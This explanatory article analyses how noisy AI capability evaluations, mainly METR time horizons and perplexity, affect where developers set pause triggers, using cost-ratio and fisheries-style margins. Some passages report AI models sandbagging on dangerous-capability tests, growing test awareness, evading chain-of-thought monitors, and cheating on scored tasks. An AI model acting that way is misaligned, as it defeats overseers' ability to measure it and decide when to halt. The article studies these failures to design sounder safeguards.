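# Fixed and Adaptive Trigger Thresholds for AI When Capability Evaluations Are Noisy

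## What a trigger rule is and how it can go wrong

Under a trigger rule for artificial intelligence (AI), a developer must take a stated step, such as pausing training or tightening security, when the measured capability of an AI system reaches a set value. The rule is meant to settle the response before commercial pressure can affect the decision. However, measurements of what AI systems can do may be wrong by a factor of two or more.

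Suppose a developer has promised to pause training once its newest model reaches a time horizon of 32 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Testers measure 26 hours, so the developer does not yet have to pause. But their 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 67 hours, and there is about a one in three chance that the model is already past 32 hours. (This calculation assumes that errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale and that the testers knew nothing else about the model.) The developer may well stop training if it considers the interval rather than only the 26-hour estimate.

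METR, the research organisation that introduced the time horizon, had an easier case in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To judge whether the model was near a dangerous level, METR projected six months of further progress and used the 97.5th percentile of the projections, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, instead of the central estimate. It judged that most reasonable projections stayed under 20 hours, which was still too low for catastrophic risk by the two routes it was examining: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that sustains itself outside human control. The margin was wide enough that measurement error could not change the conclusion, but it has since shrunk. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's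 Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Who uses trigger rules

Developers write trigger rules into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. These rules are usually based on capability, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Law has so far relied on computing power. The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using computing power only as an initial filter, since it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. A limit on risk itself would be more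 principled, they argue, but risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on, which leaves capability as the main trigger for now. Trigger rules are also central to proposals for a conditional pause, under which development stops once evaluations show a stated level of risk.

A conditional pause ends when the developer can show that the risk will not arise. Supporters prefer it to an immediate, unconditional pause because it lets safety researchers work with more capable models, and because more people will agree to stop once danger has been demonstrated than to stop now. Critics worry that no pause would follow if a model went from well below the threshold to well above it between two tests, or deliberately underperformed on a test. Supporters answer that the trigger can be set far below the danger level. Critics reply that a margin wide enough to absorb a sudden jump might put the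 trigger at a level current models have already reached. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how fast capability can rise between tests.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a small conditional pause adopted by the AI company Magic. If Magic's engineers see its models pass set scores on ordinary benchmarks, they must tell the leadership and the board, and the company starts running evaluations for dangerous capabilities. If those evaluations are not ready, Magic halts development until they are. An easy, crude measurement thus triggers a more careful one. The review describes this part as clear but recommends adding an explicit threshold for pausing development once a dangerous capability is found.

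In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using perplexity as a common yardstick across developers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Pachocki proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. A week later OpenAI's leaders backed industry-wide limits, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

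Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a simple version of the idea but think other proposals are better. They point out that Pachocki does not name an adjudicator. They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds, so capability could jump once the limit is lifted.

Other schemes have the same aim but require different observations. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce several such schemes. For minimum shares of computing power devoted to safety research and to customers, the regulator needs to know how a company classifies its computing. For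 a cap on existential risk of, say, 1% per company per month, outside assessors must estimate the risk itself. A capability trigger falls between these two in difficulty.

### From capability to action

Six links connect what a model can do with what its developer does about it.

| Link | What happens | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|
| True capability | The model has some level of ability, given good prompting, tools and training | Nobody observes this level directly |
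| Evaluation | Testers run the model on a set of tasks and score it | Measurement error: broken tasks, too few tasks, runs cut short |
| Estimate | Testers infer the true capability from all the scores | Estimation error: any measurement error that remains, plus whatever the tests cannot show |
| Comparison | Someone sets the estimate against the trigger | The danger level is wrong, or the trigger is the wrong distance from it |
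| Order | The rule requires the action | Implementation error begins here if people dispute or delay the order |
| Action | Staff pause the training run or take the other stated step | Implementation error: the action is late, partial or absent |

Measurement error is the difference between an evaluation's score and the score it would produce if testers could run it without limits or flaws. For example, METR found seven problematic tasks in its suite, and excluding them raised its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

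Estimation error is the gap between a model's true capability and the capability that testers infer from all their measurements, and it can be large even when every task works. One source is the elicitation gap, the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training, which leads them to underestimate it. METR tried alternative software set-ups for the model, but they seemed to perform worse than METR's own. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not independently verify, that the company had shared any techniques known only internally that drastically improved performance. Benchmark scores can also overstate what a model would manage in messier conditions. For example, AI agents that completed many hour-long coding tasks in METR's suite made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

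Two values in this comparison are easy to confuse. The danger level is the true capability at which the action would be warranted, and the trigger is the measured value at which the rule requires it. The margin between them allows for error. With a danger level of 32 hours and a trigger of 16, the margin is one doubling. Setting the danger level is itself a matter of judgement. Koessler and colleagues would derive it by deciding how much risk is acceptable, modelling the pathways from capability to harm, and finding the capability at which the risk exceeds that limit. If the model of harm is wrong, the danger level will be wrong too, and better testing will not correct it. How to determine that a model has crossed an agreed danger level is also an open question, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

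Implementation error is the gap between the action a rule requires and what the developer does. It does not depend on the quality of the tests. Even if the estimate is exact, when the rule requires a pause and one team keeps its training run going for another month, the developer has failed to pause.

### False alarms, misses and two kinds of error

A false alarm occurs when the developer acts while capability is below the danger level, and a miss occurs when the developer doesn't act while capability is above it. Suppose the danger level is a horizon of 32 hours and, for simplicity, the trigger is set at the same value. If a model's true horizon is 24 hours but testers measure 40, the developer pauses unnecessarily. If the true horizon is 40 hours but testers measure 24, the developer keeps training a model that is already above the danger level. Lowering the trigger prevents some misses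 but causes more false alarms.

A false alarm delays useful work and may let a rival catch up. Anews reports that OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, cited this competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several pacing proposals, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. A needless pause of several months could therefore use up most of that lead. A miss may do far more harm, because the dangers these rules address include loss of control over an AI system, which may be irreversible.

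How often each mistake occurs depends on whether the error is random or a bias. Random error scatters measurements on both sides of the truth. Bias pushes them all the same way. With capability counted in doublings, a simple model is

measured capability = true capability + bias + random error.

If the random error has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging four independent tests therefore halves the standard deviation but does not change the bias. Random error causes both false alarms and misses, while a bias towards low scores causes mainly misses.

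Whether an error counts as random depends partly on how the tests are repeated. METR's uncertainty comes largely from the choice of tasks, so its errors for different models are highly correlated. Four evaluations on one set of tasks therefore provide much less information than four on independent sets, and if a developer always uses the same set, an unlucky choice of tasks biases every result. For example, removing the problematic tasks from METR's suite raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 28% and that of an earlier model, GPT-5, by about the same percentage. The comparison between the two models barely changed, but both moved closer to any fixed threshold.

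Perplexity would also introduce biases. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A naive comparison would therefore place Anthropic's models too close to the limit. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces a list of weaknesses in which Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason in written steps before it answers drastically raises its capability without reducing its perplexity at all. This bias is more dangerous because a limit on perplexity alone would miss the gain in capability.

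### Two meanings of "adaptive"

With a fixed threshold, the danger level and the trigger both stay the same as evidence arrives. An adaptive threshold changes, but people use "adaptive" in two senses.

In one usage of "adaptive", the trigger moves because the measurement has become more or less accurate. If testers halve their error, the danger level is still 32 hours, but the margin below it can shrink, so the trigger rises towards 32. If new models become too capable for the test tasks to measure well, the error grows and the trigger should fall.

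In the other usage, the danger level moves because the world has changed. OpenAI's leaders used this sense when they wrote that limits could evolve as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. In Gan's model, the regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, and accumulated safety knowledge lowers the risk from each later AI model, so a more capable one fits under the same cap. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final AI model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without protection, and safety research would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times to bring it down to the cap.

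New knowledge can change the danger level a rule uses even when the actual danger has not changed. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology whose risks people discover both by developing it and by waiting. It finds that limits that adapt to what people learn are robust to differences in how a firm learns and what it wants.

Changing the margin requires different evidence from changing the danger level. A developer who raises a trigger from 16 to 24 hours because its tests have improved should be able to show less scatter or a smaller elicitation gap. If the reason is better safeguards, the developer should show that they work. The two changes can also cancel out. If better safeguards raise the danger level from 32 to 64 hours while worse tests widen the margin from one doubling to two, the trigger stays at 16 hours.

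### The running example

One hypothetical case makes it possible to compare rules in numbers. It rests on four assumptions.

- The danger level is a time horizon of 32 hours. This figure is invented for illustration.
- Capability doubles every 4 months. This is the faster of two trends that METR has fitted to its data; the other, over a longer period, has a doubling time of 7 months.
- The estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings and no bias, except where a calculation adds one. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans about 2.7 doublings. Such an interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, which gives roughly 0.7.
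- A miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm. This ratio is invented too.

An error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the measured horizon by about 1.6, which is equivalent to 2.8 months of progress. A model exactly at the danger level would measure between 12 and 83 hours in 95% of tests. The case of the model measured at 26 hours uses the same standard deviation.

The example probably makes the tests look more accurate than they are. METR's interval leaves out much of the estimation error, including most of the elicitation gap, and the danger level of 32 hours is twice the length at which METR calls its present measurements unreliable. The time horizon is also a narrow proxy for danger, since METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The example's results are calculated from these assumptions, and a different danger level or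 cost ratio would change them.

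## How far capability measurements can be off

METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans the equivalent of 11 months of progress in the running example. The interval accounts only for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. Faulty tasks, scoring choices, weak elicitation, models that recognise a test and tests that miss the dangerous ability can all add further error. Most of these errors are biases, so repeating the same test does not reduce them.

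| Source of error | Random or bias | Direction | Does more testing shrink it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks or runs | Random, but shared by every model tested on the same tasks | Either | New tasks do; more runs of old tasks do little |
| Faulty tasks, wrong task lengths | Mostly bias | Depends on the fault | No; testers must repair or re-time the tasks |
| Scoring and curve-fitting choices | Bias | Either; METR's fitting choices mostly raise the horizons of strong models | No |
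| Elicitation gap | Bias | Down | Only if testers try better methods |
| Models that recognise a test | Bias | Usually towards looking less dangerous | No, unless the model cannot recognise the new tests |
| Scores that do not track the danger | Bias | Depends on the danger | No; testers need a different test |

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. A task's length is the average time people took to complete it under timed conditions, or a researcher's estimate if there are no such times. The model being tested usually attempts each task eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

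METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to task length. In a review of its own method from March 2026, METR (2026) gives the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

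Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. These imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6. If the curve kept that shape beyond the longest tasks in the suite, the model would complete about 36% of 32-hour tasks. If a danger level is stated as a 50% horizon, a model well below it may therefore still succeed quite often at tasks of that length.

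METR repeatedly draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its own results, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each draw. The spread of the resulting h values gives the interval.

### Too few tasks

METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, which often amounts to a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6 the interval was even wider, from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The upper end of its interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end. The running example assumes symmetric errors, so it understates the chance that a strong model is much more capable than measured.

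METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from so few long tasks can be. Suppose a tester has 31 tasks of equal length, and the model always solves some and never solves the others. If it solves half, the 95% interval for its success rate on tasks of that length runs from about 32% to 68%. With a β of 0.6, a difference of 18 percentage points in success corresponds to a factor of about three in task length, so the horizon could be about a third of the estimate or about three times the estimate.

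More runs would not help this tester, since each task gives the same result every time. In general, if success varies between tasks with variance a and between runs of the same task with variance b, the average over K tasks with n runs each has variance

a/K + b/(Kn).

Extra runs reduce only the second term. METR already runs most tasks eight times, so it needs new tasks far more than more runs of existing ones.

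A few tasks can change the result substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR recalculated models' time horizons without them. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time and the previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects the small number of tasks.

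METR has since added longer tasks, including some that humans would need far longer to finish than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results and describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that model is already past the invented danger level of 32 hours.

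Longer tasks should help set an upper bound on the horizon, but testers rarely know how long they take a human. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite.

### Faulty tasks and wrong task lengths

Automatic checks that reject correct work lower a model's score, and tasks that give away their answers raise it. Repeating the test doesn't average out these errors, because the faults are present on every run. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the seven problematic tasks that METR found when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had lowered that model's time horizon, and METR removed other flawed tasks when it moved to its January suite. OpenAI also found faulty tasks when it audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of programming problems that developers use to compare models.

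Benchmark faults that reject correct solutions hide the most capability in the strongest models. If a tenth of the tasks in a benchmark fail every solution, a model that could solve every task scores 90%, and one that could solve a fifth of them scores 18%. As models improve, their scores approach the 90% ceiling set by the faulty tasks.

Even a task that works properly may have the wrong recorded length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Among the tasks with the longest recorded lengths, overestimates probably outnumber underestimates, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. This tends to inflate the horizons of the most capable models. One tentative correction by METR would cut those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could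 be anywhere from zero to 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, leaving out people who gave up or failed. Accounting for them makes the tasks look longer and raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The direction of the net error in task lengths is therefore unclear, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about five months of progress in the running example.

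The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. A bias could affect the growth rate as well as the horizons if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

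### Scoring and curve-fitting choices

The largest disagreement over a single model came from how to score cheating. METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. Either choice can be defended, because a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring has not shown whether it can do the task, and finding the flaw may itself take skill.

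The lowest and highest of these values are more than 4.5 doublings apart, over six times the standard deviation in the running example. With a danger level of 32 hours and a trigger of 16 hours, the developer could continue training if the first value were used but would have to pause under either of the others. Running the tests again would not settle which value to use. A trigger rule has to specify how cheating is treated before anyone sees the result.

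Curve-fitting matters less, though it still affects the strongest models. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches the 50% mark at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or a little over one month of progress in the running example.

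Better results on short tasks can also lower the estimated horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper and there were too few long tasks to constrain it.

METR tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted unseen results best. Most of the alternatives give estimates within METR's published intervals and suggest that its central estimates for strong models are somewhat high, which is the safer error for a trigger rule.

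Doublings may also represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI system can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in line with the logarithm of human time. This supports counting in doublings at the longer horizons the running example uses, although there is little evidence above 30 hours.

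### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap can only lead testers to underestimate a model, since their best result is a lower bound on what it can do. The effect of written reasoning shows how large the gap can be. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that it normally writes before answering. (The full range is 8 minutes to 1 hour because the test suite is nearly too easy for the model.) The reported horizon with reasoning is a working week, which is 60 to 160 times the probable estimate. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

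Any competent tester today lets a model reason, but in 2023 nobody knew how much reasoning would add. Pachocki writes for OpenAI that GPT-4 was already proficient at using a chain of thought, and that this prompted the company to develop the ability deliberately, which led to modern reasoning models. Testers who measured GPT-4 in its first weeks could not have used techniques that had not been invented. Testers therefore cannot measure some of the elicitation gap at the time of testing. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a pause cannot recall copies that people already have.

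### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than in real use. If it deliberately does worse on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, the measurement will be too low. For example, if a model with a true horizon of 40 hours holds back by one doubling, testers will measure about 20 hours, and averaging ten such tests will make them more confident in this underestimate.

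The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of biological tests, and thezvi raises sandbagging as a possible reason. The evidence for sandbagging is weak, because random error could also produce a small drop and the model did slightly better than its predecessor on the harder biological tests.

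These findings show that awareness is increasing, but they don't measure how much it lowers capability scores. The trend is still a concern for trigger rules. Pachocki expects awareness of both evaluation and training to increase further as models improve. If that happens, the bias will be greatest in the models closest to a danger level, and measured progress could slow while real progress continues.

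Testers can respond by making evaluations more like real use, or by studying how models perform in real use. The second approach requires developers to share internal records, which has begun to happen.

### Scores that do not track the danger

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

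Some of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's task lengths are based on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave benchmark horizons three to four times too long. The OpenAI figure also depends on Naam's own adjustment, which raises it to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the tools the models used.

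OpenAI's averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates, which a single horizon cannot represent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve finished models to users.

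Critics had expected such a gap. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and cites METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. According to the list, a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or pose severe risks. That goes too far, since horizons do rank models and reveal a trend, but the list explains well why a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do 12 hours of somebody's job.

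In November, as part of its update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another November test, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

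Benchmarks, then, seem to overstate how well models can automate research, but it would be a mistake to discount scores equally for every danger. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Hacking can be checked in this way too, because an attempt to break into a computer system either succeeds or fails. The attacker can also try again, so benchmark scores may be a much better guide to hacking than to research.

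Testers can also try to measure the danger directly, though less precisely. Anthropic has committed to having certain security and monitoring measures in place by the time its AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it covers only the kinds of task that are easy to measure. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report. The estimate is a far more direct measure of the danger than any time horizon, but it still can't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold in its commitment.

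### Perplexity as a contrasting measure

Perplexity has the opposite strengths. Testers give a model a text it did not see in training and record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token, or piece of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the text. OpenAI calculates it on its own internal code.

Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. In more familiar terms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (These are geometric means, and they assume natural logarithms.)

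Every token in the text is a small test, so the random error can be tiny. Suppose the text has a million tokens and −ln p has a standard deviation of 2 from token to token. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average would be 2/√1,000,000, or 0.002. The difference between GPT-4 and the model that solved the mathematics problems is 0.15. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real error would be larger. OpenAI's test text is fairly small, as thezvi notes, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the company's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Even so, testers can measure perplexity much more precisely than a time horizon of many hours.

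Pachocki lists four weaknesses.

- Developers use different test texts and different training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances made after the first stage of training.
- Nobody knows the lowest value that a perfect predictor could reach.

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to judge how much a given improvement matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor were 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove 15% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor.

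Better procedures can solve part of the comparison problem. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, split into tokens OpenAI's way, and obtained 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies that split text differently could report bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the raw text instead of the number of tokens. They would still need a shared test text, and other developers may not get the opportunity Microsoft had to use OpenAI's.

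The other objections concern what perplexity means. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports. According to thezvi, a measure of the first training stage alone misses at least half of what matters. OpenAI's own graph supports this, as it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period. A trigger based on perplexity would hardly have registered that 90-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings.

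Pachocki acknowledges that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels of perplexity. He expects further transformative capabilities at perplexities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Testers could measure a new model's perplexity as 0.70, with an error of less than 0.01, and still not know whether it can break into a power company's network.

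## Setting a fixed threshold for an uncertain measurement

How far the trigger should be below the 32-hour danger level depends on the size of the measurement error, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and how sure anyone is that 32 hours is the right danger level. The last factor matters most in the running example.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability, given the test result, that a model is past the danger level. A developer that carries on has an expected loss of p × C(miss). A developer that pauses has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), since the pause is a mistake only if the model is below the danger level. Pausing costs less when

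p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

In the running example, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should pause once p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The model that measured 26 hours in the opening example had a one-in-three chance of being past 32 hours, so continuing would have an expected loss about ten times that of pausing.

To turn this into a trigger, count capability in doublings and suppose that errors are normal with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that testers know nothing about the model except its score m. (Other information, such as the trend of earlier models, would change p but not the rule.) The chance that the model exceeds the danger level D is then Φ((m − D)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance equals the accepted probability when m is

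trigger = D − zσ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the accepted probability in the upper tail. For 1/21, z is about 1.67. With σ at 0.7 doublings the margin is 1.17 doublings, and the trigger is 32/2^1.17, or about 14.2 hours. At one doubling every four months, measured capability will on average reach the trigger about 4.7 months before true capability reaches 32 hours.

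Most of the pauses this rule requires near the trigger would be unnecessary. Of models that measure exactly 14.2 hours, 20 out of 21 are below the danger level. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would set off a pause about three times in four. Anyone who finds this intolerable would need to argue for a different cost ratio, because 20 to 1 means accepting up to twenty needless pauses to avoid one miss.

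### What moves the trigger

The table gives the trigger, in hours, for several cost ratios and three sizes of error. The danger level is 32 hours throughout.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | σ = 0.35 doublings | σ = 0.7 doublings | σ = 1.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 14 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 7.1 | 1.6 |

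The margin is proportional to the error but grows slowly with the cost ratio. Doubling the error from 0.7 to 1.4 lowers the trigger slightly more than raising the cost ratio from 20 to 1,000 does. If one person puts the ratio at 20 and another puts it at 100, they would pause less than two months apart, so people can disagree widely about how bad a miss would be and still roughly agree on a trigger.

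Halving the error raises the trigger from 14.2 to about 21 hours. The developer can then train for another 2.3 months at the same accepted probability, which roughly measures the value of better testing to the developer. Testers have to allow for any bias separately. If they know that weak elicitation hides one doubling, they should halve the trigger from 14.2 to 7.1 hours.

Setting a trigger for a very high cost ratio requires knowing more about the measurement errors than anyone does. Suppose the errors follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes extreme errors more common than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the trigger rises only from 14 to 15 hours, but at 1,000 to 1 it falls from 7.1 to 2.7 hours.

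Treating the harm from each kind of error as constant is also a simplification. A model slightly past the danger level is probably less dangerous than one three doublings past it. If both harms grew in proportion to the model's distance from the danger level, still at a ratio of 20 to 1, the trigger would be about 18 hours.

The costs also depend on the action. If closer monitoring cost a fiftieth as much as a pause and prevented the same harm, its cost ratio would be 1,000 to 1 and the developer should start it at 7.1 hours. A single danger level can therefore justify several triggers, with the least costly precautions starting first.

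### Which bound to use, and who has to prove what

Many rules compare the danger level with the best estimate, the upper end of the interval or the lower end, without specifying costs. Each choice still implies a cost ratio. The figures below use the running example and a 95% interval.

| The developer pauses when | Trigger | Average timing | Accepted probability | Implied view of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
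| The upper bound reaches 32 hours | 12.4 hours | 5.5 months before the crossing | 2.5% | A miss is 39 times as bad |
| The best estimate reaches 32 hours | 32 hours | At the crossing | 50% | The two mistakes are equally bad |
| The lower bound reaches 32 hours | 83 hours | 5.5 months after the crossing | 97.5% | A false alarm is 39 times as bad |

The upper-bound convention puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the model is below the danger level before training continues. Under the lower-bound convention, anyone who wants a pause must show that the model is above it. Using the best estimate treats the two sides alike, as a civil court does when it decides on the balance of probabilities.

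For Claude Mythos Preview, whose interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, this choice determines whether a pause is required. The upper bound is past the invented danger level of 32 hours, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 21.6 hours, is not. With a 32-hour threshold, only the upper-bound convention would require a pause. The cost-ratio rule would also require one, because its threshold is 14.2 hours, which is below the midpoint.

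The conventions also give developers different incentives for testing. If the error halves, the upper-bound trigger rises from 12.4 to 20 hours, so a developer that wants to keep training benefits from more precise tests. The lower-bound trigger falls from 83 to 51 hours, which gives the same developer a reason to keep its tests imprecise. Halving the error does not change a trigger based on the best estimate.

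An upper bound protects people only if the interval reflects the measurement's actual uncertainty. A developer can narrow the interval by reducing errors or by leaving some of them out, which is one reason for someone else to decide how large the error is. American fisheries have such an arrangement.

### How fisheries set a margin

Scientists who advise fishery managers estimate an overfishing limit, the catch that results from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield. The estimate may be too high, so managers permit a smaller catch. Under the P* method they choose P*, the probability they will accept that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, describe the version that the Pacific Fishery Management Council adopted. It treats errors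 as normal on a logarithmic scale, so that

permitted catch = overfishing limit × e^(−zσ).

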